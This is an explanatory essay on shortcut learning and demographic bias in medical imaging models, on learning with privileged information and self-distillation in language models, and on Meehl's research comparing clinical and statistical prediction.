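The way technicians take chest X-rays may also help models detect race. The beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. If one racial group is X-rayed this way more often, the view carries information about race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter's 2024 study of such settings as showing that view position contributes heavily to race detection. It also cites Burns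 and colleagues, who predicted race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of gray. This count discards all the anatomy, but it could still reflect exposure settings, body build or both.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered differences in how hospitals take images. They noted that in two of their datasets all patients went through the same locations and processes, and that models trained on images from a single type of equipment still predicted race well. But one hospital can use several views, so these checks do not rule out Lotter's explanation. So far, neither confounders nor acquisition settings fully explain the chest X-ray result.

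### Encoding, use and harm

People often conflate three claims: that someone can decode race from a model's internal features, that the model uses race when it diagnoses disease, and that this use harms patients. Showing that a model can predict race from an image does not establish the second or third claim. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but acknowledged that their work had not established any new disparities.

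Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the claims separately in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using two of the same datasets, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston.

To test whether a disease-detection network encodes race, researchers usually leave the network unchanged and train only a new last layer to predict race. On CheXpert, this gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. But a network trained only on ordinary photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and even one with random, untrained weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The new layer was finding information that survives almost any transformation of the image, so its success is little evidence of what the network learned from diagnosing disease.

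Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem with colored shapes. If telling blue from orange and telling crosses from circles both required the same two measurements, combined in different ways, a network that sorts by color would also contain the measurements needed to sort by shape, even though shape has no effect on its answers. Decoding a cue from a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it, though failing to decode the cue is good evidence that the model does not.

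The researchers tested whether disease models use race by training a network to predict disease, race and sex together. They reasoned that if race helped with diagnosis, explicit training on race might improve the disease predictions, but it did not. The lack of improvement could also mean that the ordinary disease network was already using race. But race was much harder to decode from that network than from the jointly trained one, by about 0.17 in average AUC, so any use was probably weaker than it could have been.

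The researchers also examined the directions in which each network's features varied most. In the jointly trained network, the direction that best separated sick from healthy patients was largely unrelated to those that separated racial groups. The ordinary disease network showed no obvious grouping by race, but statistical tests found some differences between racial groups in its final scores, including the score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, and warned that their methods could miss a weak connection.

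The relevant evidence of harm is how often the model is wrong about each group. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models wrongly declared sick patients healthy more often if they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid.

Glocker and colleagues found a similar pattern. They set the threshold for "no finding" so that the model would wrongly clear 20% of scans that did show something. In MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly cleared 25% of these scans for Black patients and 19% for White patients. A model trained at the other hospital produced the same two percentages, which suggests that the gap came more from the patients in the test set than from one model's training. When they resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal weight and similar ages and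 rates of disease, the gap shrank to 21% against 20%. A smaller gap in CheXpert disappeared.

For pleural effusion, a difference remained in the balanced CheXpert test set, where the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. Its AUC was also lowest for Black patients, so changing the threshold would not have fully solved the problem.

Balancing a test set helps explain a gap, but it doesn't change what happens to patients. At the original threshold, the model would still have cleared Black patients in the Boston hospital too often, whether because it used their race or because they were younger on average and had different illnesses. A model can therefore harm patients of one race without using race, and using race need not cause harm, since a model could in principle need to account for a group difference to be equally accurate for everyone.

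Resampling also cannot correct the labels if doctors systematically missed a disease in one group. Glocker and colleagues point out that this would require labeling the images again.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argued more firmly that models use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the condition, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings, and compared how well they could decode an attribute from a model with how much the model's errors differed between groups. The two rose together, with correlations of 0.82 for age in predicting "no finding," 0.71 for race in predicting pleural effusion and 0.59 for sex in predicting a collapsed lung. They note, however, that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Age is especially difficult because older patients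 are more often ill, so a model that detects signs of illness well will also encode something about age.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence. Some training methods that penalize or remove demographic information closed most of the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute they examined, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites.

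### Current medical models

Most models in those studies were networks trained for one dataset. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, and add a small classifier for each diagnosis. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested three of these networks and decoded demographic attributes with AUCs of up to 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race. The figure for race is close to what Glocker and colleagues obtained from the older networks, so switching to foundation models has not removed this information.

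Askari and Golnari also tried to remove this information by transforming the networks' output so that no linear classifier could recover sex, race or age. They then trained new disease classifiers on the result, and underdiagnosis rates differed less between age groups. This is more direct evidence that the diagnoses depend on demographic information than decoding alone, because changing the information changed the diagnoses. But erasing age also erases any signs of disease that correlate with age, and they removed all three attributes at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one.

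Sutariya and Petersen found that a disease model trained on one frontal X-ray per patient encoded race much more weakly. Its AUC for race was 0.64 on patients from the training hospital and 0.62 at another hospital. They had already followed several recommended practices, including altering the training images in ways that other researchers had found to hide demographic cues. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but did not lower it at the training hospital.

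The broadest recent comparison is by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 133 classifiers on 13 public networks and tested them on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. For each group, they measured how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones (AUC) and how many errors it made when the same threshold was used for everyone.

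A model's error rates for a group can change even when its AUC for that group does not. Suppose the model's scores are 0.1 higher for every patient in one group. The ranking within that group is unchanged, and so is the AUC. But more of the group's patients now cross the threshold, so it has more false alarms and fewer missed cases than other groups.

Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. At the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 classifiers showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. But false-alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 scans of patients without the condition, and for 54 at the other, with a median gap of 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases.

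Another 299 classifiers gave similar results, including some built on networks trained on racially balanced data and some built on a network with random weights. The random network had learned nothing about race or disease, so racial cues learned in earlier training cannot be necessary for the gap. Racial cues might still contribute, since Glocker and colleagues showed that random networks pass some racial information to the final classifier. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it would work.

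Concerns about current systems extend beyond X-ray classifiers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a model trained on images and text with radiologists. The model's overall performance matched human experts, but it had pronounced demographic biases. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) treats the ability to predict demographics from tissue samples as a guide to where a model could be using demographic information, and calls for direct tests there.

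### Biology or artifact

Unseen cues in medical images can also be useful. Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for eye disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) showed that models could use these photographs to estimate a patient's age, sex, smoking status and systolic blood pressure, and to predict major heart problems such as heart attacks.

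Some of these predictions have a plausible biological basis. The retina is one of the few places where a camera can photograph blood vessels directly, and *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) cites earlier evidence that wider veins and narrower arteries there indicate a higher risk of high blood pressure. A model that measures those widths more precisely than a doctor could capture real information about the patient's circulation. The retina has no comparably familiar sign of sex, so predictions of sex are harder to explain. Sex and blood pressure are at least easy to check without anyone interpreting the photograph.

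Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, deliberately chose an absurd task for a study of this kind. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes how they used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a national arthritis study to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Nobody thinks either habit leaves a mark on the knee, but the models reached AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

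The models seem to have relied on traces of where and how each image was made. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that a network could identify with over 95% accuracy which clinical center had taken a knee X-ray. Knowing the center can help predict diet. If two centers were the same size, and 63% of patients at one ate refried beans compared with 37% at the other, a model that used only the center would predict bean-eating with an AUC of 0.63. This doesn't show that the Dartmouth models worked this way, but it does show that identifying the center could have been enough.

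Dartmouth Health also reported that the models could learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and that attempts to remove the confounding cues helped only marginally because the models found others. Some of those could be biological. For example, if men in the study drank more beer than women, a model could recognize sex from the shape of the bones and use it to guess who drinks beer. It would still be false to claim that a knee shows whether its owner drinks beer, even though the model relied on real anatomy.

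The score for predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays was not low enough to look suspicious, since one of the disease classifiers that Askari and Golnari tested on chest X-rays had an average AUC of 0.73. Knee X-rays also contain information about patients' pain that doctors' usual readings miss, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every surprising prediction made from them.

Testing at new hospitals helps tell the cases apart. A model that predicts diet by recognizing particular clinics should fail at an unfamiliar one, while the link between blood vessels and blood pressure should hold anywhere. But this test catches only artifacts that differ between hospitals. The models of Gichoya and colleagues still predicted race in external validation, though view position may have contributed, because hospitals can choose views for patients in similar ways. A stronger test is to compare patients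 imaged on the same machine with the same view and settings, or to scan the same patient twice with different settings.

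## Learning when teacher and student have different information

Hospital archives usually hold more about a patient than the image a diagnostic model will receive. They may include a specialist's report, later tests and a record of how treatment went. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a way to train on such material, which they called learning using privileged information. Privileged information is available to a teacher or during training, but not to the trained model in use.

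*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a student that learns to tell cancerous from healthy tissue in biopsy images. The teacher also has an oncologist's report on each training image, but images from new patients will come without one. The student could learn to predict the report and then diagnose from both, but predicting a whole report is probably harder than making the diagnosis. Vapnik and Vashist instead used the report for a simpler task, estimating how hard each training image is to classify.

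### SVM+

Their method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two categories. Let $x_i$ be the features of image $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ for cancer and $-1$ for healthy tissue. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $\langle w, x_i\rangle + b$, and the sign of the result is its diagnosis. Training tries to put every image on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The amount by which an image falls short is its slack, $\xi_i$. An easy image has no slack, and an image on the wrong side has a slack above 1. An ordinary SVM minimizes

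$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b\big)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The first term favors a boundary with wide clearance on both sides, and $C$ sets the penalty for slack. SVM+ replaces each slack with a prediction from the privileged information, $x_i^*$. In the form given by Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, it minimizes

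$$\tfrac12\big(\|w\|^2+\gamma\|w^*\|^2\big) + C\sum_i \big(\langle w^*,x_i^*\rangle+b^*\big)$$

subject to

$$y_i\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b\big)\ge 1-\big(\langle w^*,x_i^*\rangle+b^*\big),\qquad \langle w^*,x_i^*\rangle+b^*\ge 0.$$

$\langle w^*,x_i^*\rangle+b^*$ is the correcting function, which estimates from the oncologist's report how hard image $i$ is to classify. The constraint requires a full margin when the estimate is zero and a smaller one when it is high, so training doesn't have to distort the decision boundary to fit an ambiguous image. The term with $C$ keeps the function from rating every image as hard, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps the function simple. After training, developers discard $w^*$ and $b^*$ and classify new images with $w$ and $b$.

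The saving comes from having fewer numbers to estimate. With 1,000 images and 50 features, an ordinary SVM estimates 51 numbers for the boundary and 1,000 slacks. If ten numbers describe each report, SVM+ estimates the same 51 for the boundary but replaces the 1,000 slacks with a correcting function that has only 11 numbers to estimate.

Theory suggests that this could make learning much faster. An SVM's error approaches the lowest achievable level at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ when no boundary separates the training data perfectly, and $1/n$ when one does, where $n$ is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 100 examples at the faster rate bring the error as close to that level as 10,000 at the slower one. An oracle that supplied the correct slacks would give an SVM the faster rate even on data it can't separate, and SVM+ uses privileged information as a substitute for that oracle. This works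 only if a simple function of the reports can predict the slacks well.

*On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) works out how simple the function must be for a related method. In this method, the privileged information determines which training examples to ignore, and the learner minimizes the number of examples it either ignores or misclassifies. This suits labels of uneven quality. For the labelers in the earlier example who missed birds at the end of a long shift, a record of when they labeled each photograph could help training discount the labels from that period.

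The VC dimension of a set of rules measures its flexibility as the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed in 2010 that the combined dimension of the classifier and the correcting function, which uses the privileged information, is the sum of their separate dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample in which two sets of dimension $d$ combine into one of dimension $3d$. Their corrected analysis shows that the worst-case guarantee can improve on ordinary learning only if the correcting function's dimension is at most about 2.25 times the classifier's. Correcting functions that use high-resolution copies of low-resolution training images could easily exceed that limit. Such information may still help in practice, since the result covers only worst cases and one method.

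### Generalized distillation

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's predictions, usually so that a small model can replace a large one. Lopez-Paz and colleagues combined it with privileged information in three steps:

1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict the label $y_i$ from the privileged information $x_i^*$.
2. Turn the teacher's scores into softened labels, $s_i=\sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$, where $\sigma$ converts scores into probabilities and a higher temperature $T$ makes them less extreme. With scores of 4 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, the probability of cancer is 98% at $T=1$ and 73% at $T=4$.
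3. Train a student $f_s$, which sees only $x_i$, on both sets of labels by minimizing

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. At $\lambda=0$, the student learns only from the original labels. A softened label contains more information than a yes or no; for example, a 55% chance of cancer marks the image as borderline.

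To explain when this helps, Lopez-Paz and colleagues compared two upper bounds on how far the student's error exceeds the lowest achievable error:

$$\underbrace{O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_s|}{\sqrt n}\right)+\varepsilon_s}_{\text{learning alone}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_s|+|\mathcal F_t|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_l}_{\text{learning from the teacher}}.$$

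$|\mathcal F_s|$ and $|\mathcal F_t|$ measure the flexibility of the student and the teacher. The $\varepsilon$ terms are errors that more data cannot remove: $\varepsilon_s$ for a student learning alone, $\varepsilon_t$ for the teacher, and $\varepsilon_l$ for the student's attempt to copy the teacher. A teacher helps if it is simple and accurate, and if softened labels speed up learning enough to make $\alpha$ greater than ½. The benefit is largest when examples are scarce. But these learning rates are assumptions, and the only argument for a higher $\alpha$ is that softened labels carry more information.

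A teacher's advantage can also disappear when the privileged information is removed. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates the potential of privileged information (how much better a predictor could do if it always had it) from its realization (how much of that improvement remains without it). The paper proposes a way to estimate the potential from training data alone. In one test, a model had to learn the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was which cluster each point came from. Across different amounts of overlap, the estimate correlated at 0.91 with the actual improvement on new data. In another test, both the estimate and the improvement shrank toward zero as the researchers made the privileged information less reliable. But in both tests, removing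 the privileged information left the learned parameters unchanged, so neither shows how well the estimate works when the advantage is hard to transfer.

### Language models as their own teachers

That difficulty is central to recent work on language models. In on-policy self-distillation, which Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, teacher and student are copies of the same model. The student writes an answer to, say, a mathematics problem. The teacher receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's answer. At each point in that answer, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student gets detailed feedback without the need for a larger model.

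Having the solution helps the teacher solve problems. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on problems that each had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. In new attempts, the models solved at most 3% without the solution and 41% to 64% with it, though a third of the improved answers closely copied it. When Qiu and Agarwal showed the teachers partial answers containing an error, the teachers recognized only 13% to 26% of them as wrong, and having the solution did not reliably help.

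The students gained little from the teacher's access to the solution. Qwen3 can reason at length before answering or skip that stage, and the largest gains came when the teacher used the reasoning mode and the student didn't. In that setup, students did better on competition problems when the teacher had not seen the solution, by 15.2 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 with the 8-billion one. The smallest model showed a 1.4-point difference that could be due to chance. These students mostly learned how the same model behaves when it reasons at length.

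Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, reached the same conclusion about mathematics. They also examined a related method for coding, whose published gains had been measured on the same problems used for training. On new problems, the method lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

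Privileged information has worked better for agents that use tools. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of a stronger model and showed them only to the teacher. The best versions of their main method brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 31.1% on a customer service test and 44.1% on a travel planning test, compared with 23.9% and 27.5% for reinforcement learning without the records. Privileged information plausibly works better for agents because they can look up much of what the records contain, such as a customer's order number. With this method, the records generally worked best when they helped the teacher without making it behave very differently from the student.

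The kind of information the teacher has also matters. In *DOPD* (2026), students did worse when their teachers had the final answer than when the teachers had no privileged information, and hints that outlined the steps without the details helped most. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information and found that the useful ones directed training at the student's mistakes. How much the information helped the teacher poorly predicted how much it helped the student.

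Robert and Qader give reasons to be careful with all such scores. One popular competition test has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points, and even random training signals can improve Qwen models. Most of the experiments above used Qwen, although the largest loss on new coding problems occurred in another model, OLMo.

### When the student sees more than the teacher

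When a model uses an unseen cue, U, the labeler is the teacher but has less information than the student.

Labelers can still convey which examples are hard. They can record how sure they were, and developers can count how often they disagreed. If six out of ten radiologists see pneumonia on a scan, a softened label of 0.6 preserves that disagreement. Some evidence suggests that a teacher's uncertainty is useful even when its answers are wrong. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that students improved under some teachers that had solved none of the training problems, and attributes the gains to the pattern of the teacher's uncertainty. Those teachers were language models, however, and human uncertainty may not have the same effect.

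Sharmanska and colleagues assume that an example that is hard to classify with the privileged information will also be hard without it. This is reasonable when the teacher sees more than the student, but it can fail when the student sees more, because a scan that divides radiologists may be easy for a model that detects U. Giving that scan less weight in training does little harm, but training the model to output 0.6 teaches it to be less certain than it could be.

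The guarantees do not carry over to cases where U matters and labelers can't perceive it, because the teacher's error $\varepsilon_t$ stays large however many examples they label. Suppose the best possible labeler without U is right 80% of the time, and a predictor with U could be right 95% of the time. For a student that only imitates the labeler, the bound then allows a 15-point shortfall even with unlimited data. The student may do better, since students sometimes outperform weak teachers, but this theory does not guarantee it.

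Another problem is that SVM+ treats $y_i$ as the truth, while labelers may make mistakes that depend on U. Ignoring unreliable labels, as in Sharoni and Sabato's setting, requires information about which ones are unreliable. Labelers who don't know about U can't provide that information, and they may be most confident where they are wrong.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Many models learn by imitating demonstrations, such as answers that people have written. Suppose an expert's action $a$ depends on a fact $h$ that the student cannot see. From the student's position, the probability of each action is

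$$P(a)=\sum_h P(a\mid h)\,P(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of each possible fact given everything the student can see. A perfect imitator chooses actions with these probabilities. This is equivalent to guessing $h$ at random according to $P(h)$ and then acting as the expert would after observing it.

For example, suppose an expert looks at a flipped coin and always announces the result correctly and without hesitation. A student that learns from the expert but can't see the coin will announce "heads" and "tails" equally often. It never answers "I don't know," because the expert never did. It is wrong half the time but always sounds as certain as the expert. If the expert also bet a month's salary on each result, the student would do that too.

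Training gives no sign that the student lacks information. The student's probabilities are exactly right, at 50% each, and only the announcements are overconfident. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) proved the corresponding result for self-distillation in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, showing that the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the hidden context. The remaining loss equals the information the teacher's choices contain about that context. For the coin, this is one bit, which further training cannot remove.

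*PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a perfect teacher has no effect. The task is to write a string of identical bits, and the student starts by choosing each bit at random. With ten bits, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher can see the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends that bit at every position, so a string written by the teacher would always pass. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so on average the teacher recommends each value half the time, which is what the student already does.

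Hossain and colleagues measured how much a teacher's success depends on information the student can't see. They cut off students' answers to mathematics problems partway through and had the same model finish them with and without the solution. When the original answer was wrong, the smallest model reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original was correct, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. They then trained students mostly on correct answers, where seeing the solution gives the teacher little advantage. This improved models of three sizes by 3.2 to 3.8 points on average, while the gain from ordinary self-distillation fell from 3.05 points in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest.

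The same thing can happen when the student and expert have the same information but differ in ability. If an expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, a student that is bad at it will learn to use one just as rarely. Giving the student more information would not help.

### Imitating someone who knows less

Suppose a model can determine the correct answer to every yes-or-no question, and it learns from a labeler who is right 60% of the time. If the model can't predict which answers the labeler will get wrong, it imitates the labeler best by giving the correct answer a probability of 60%. The trained model can still determine every correct answer. It will be right 60% of the time if it samples answers according to these probabilities, and every time if it always gives the more likely answer.

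This escape is unavailable if the model can tell which questions the labeler gets wrong. For example, the labeler might share a popular misconception or always get questions with a double negative wrong. The best imitation then reproduces every mistake, and the model is right 60% of the time however it picks its answers. Training favors this outcome because it lowers the average loss from 0.67 to zero. Someone who tested the model would conclude that it knew no more than the labeler. The model would also copy the labeler's habits of looking things up, even though it already had the answers.

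One model can make both kinds of imitation error. A labeler may have more information than the model about local customs and less about chemistry, so that the model makes confident but unsupported claims about customs and repeats the labeler's mistakes about chemistry.

### Invention and withholding

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to language models in a 2023 talk. Goldberg (2023) retells and extends the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Developers often fine-tune a model on questions with human-written answers. If the model already has the information in an answer, it learns to report that information. Otherwise, it may memorize the answer or learn the more general habit of producing something plausible. Developers can't leave out the harmful examples because they don't know what information the model has.

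That is invention, like the student calling the coin. Goldberg also describes withholding, in which a model trained on another model's answers may learn to say "I don't know" wherever the other model did, even where the trained model knows the answer.

The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning on the student's own answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing the coin flip then loses 1 point on average, so the student does better to say "I don't know". In general, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

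But the remedy depends on correct scores. If the labeler who is right 60% of the time assigns them, a model that always answers truthfully gains a point on 60% of questions and loses 3 on the rest, for an average of −0.6. It would score better by withholding every answer, and better still by learning to give the answers the labeler believes.

Replies to Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found that models fine-tuned on demonstrations made things up less than the original models or models trained with RLHF. Another reader answered that the advantage over RLHF appeared only in the largest model. The other objection was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights may teach it the missing fact, the way its original training taught it other facts. These objections count against the strong claim that demonstrations always make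 models invent more, but not against the narrower claim that a model can learn confidence it has no basis for.

An experiment in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) supports the narrower claim. The researchers counted words such as "wait," "perhaps" and "maybe" in a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. The answers averaged about 183 of these words when the model worked without help and about 9 when it could see the solution. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other and tested them without solutions.

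| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

All the training answers were correct, so checking them for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. The model was harmed by copying the manner of a writer who already had the solution. Answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so some of the damage may come from shorter reasoning rather than from lost doubt. The effect depends on the task. In chemistry, self-distillation shortened answers while quickly improving scores, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a narrower range of problems.

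This is compatible with the proof by Hossain and colleagues, which implies that the best student's probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average. The coin-calling student, for example, splits its calls evenly between heads and tails and never expresses doubt.

The evidence for withholding is much weaker. Withholding follows from the same formula, but Goldberg reports no experiment that tests it. It is also harder to detect than invention, because anyone who knows the right answer can catch an invented one, while an "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the model knows.

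## Why simple formulas predict better than clinicians

A model trained on labels that are correct 60% of the time can be correct more often than that if the labeler's mistakes follow no pattern the model can learn. Psychologists found a similar effect decades before language models existed, using formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two methods better predicts what a person will do from a file of test scores, life history and interview notes. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head. In mechanical prediction, also called actuarial or statistical, a fixed rule combines it, so the same file always produces the same answer. The question is about how to combine information, since a formula can include cues that only a person can gather, such as a nurse's rating of how anxious a patient seems. *Clinical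 versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making this question central to applied psychology and defending it against critics who thought it was contrived.

### What the comparisons found

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison between formulas and clinicians back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many favored success. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

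In other early studies the experts had much more information than the formula. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counselors also had other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

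Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% and 49%. Many of the items were vague impressions that psychiatrists routinely form, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined them. The staff also judged the treatment's outcomes, which probably made their own predictions look better than they were.

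Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons by 1954. The formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians in all but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie.

Grove later led a much larger review of 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, mental health, job success, parole and business failure. Grove and Meehl treated a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, they reported that 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the clinician and 64 were about equal. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and found an average advantage of about 10% for the formulas.

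In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had plus more, and in none did the formula have more. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, perhaps because a vivid personal impression drew their attention away from better cues. Their training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect that chance and the clinicians' extra information explain those results.

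Grove and Meehl call this literature "almost 100% consistent," counting ties in the formula's favor. That is partly reasonable, because formulas usually cost less and the clinicians often had better information. Still, nearly half the studies were ties, so it is safer to conclude only that clinicians seldom win. Comparisons limited to mental health practitioners also favor statistical methods, which were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous ones. The case is weaker for the rules that doctors use to diagnose physical illness, which rarely beat doctors' own judgment. The rules and the doctors often differ mainly in their thresholds, so that one misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms.

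Hiring and admissions are a good test because the experts often know the job or the school well. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Result predicted | Formula | Experts |
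|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In many cases, the experts again had more information than the formula. A formula fitted to one group of applicants usually does somewhat worse on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five results but did not reverse for any.

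Even crude weights work well. Burgess used no weights, and Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes using equal weights to help choose a bullet for the Denver police. Suppose a prediction depends on two uncorrelated cues, measured on the same scale, and the first should count twice as much as the second. A formula that weights them equally will still correlate at 0.95 with the ideal formula. If the cues correlate with each other at 0.5, that figure rises to 0.98. Accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Fitted weights are still better when there is enough data to fit them, and they gave the best results in the 136 studies.

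### The lens model

If experts know which cues matter and the exact weights hardly matter, it is not obvious why formulas predict better than experts. In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik provided a way to analyze this. He pictured a person looking at an outcome through a set of cues, as if through a lens. The cues are related to both the outcome and the person's judgment, and a researcher can fit a formula to each relationship.

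Let $L$ be the judge's ratings and $Y$ the outcomes for the same cases. One linear formula, a weighted sum of the cues, predicts the ratings as well as possible, and another predicts the outcomes. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker showed that the judge's accuracy is

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The terms are all correlations:

- $r$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
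- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the ratings and the formula fitted to them. It measures how consistently the judge follows a single set of weights.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well the judge's usual weights match the best ones.
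- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas fail to explain. It is positive when the judge departs from their usual weights in the right direction, because of a cue the formula leaves out or a pattern that a weighted sum can't express.

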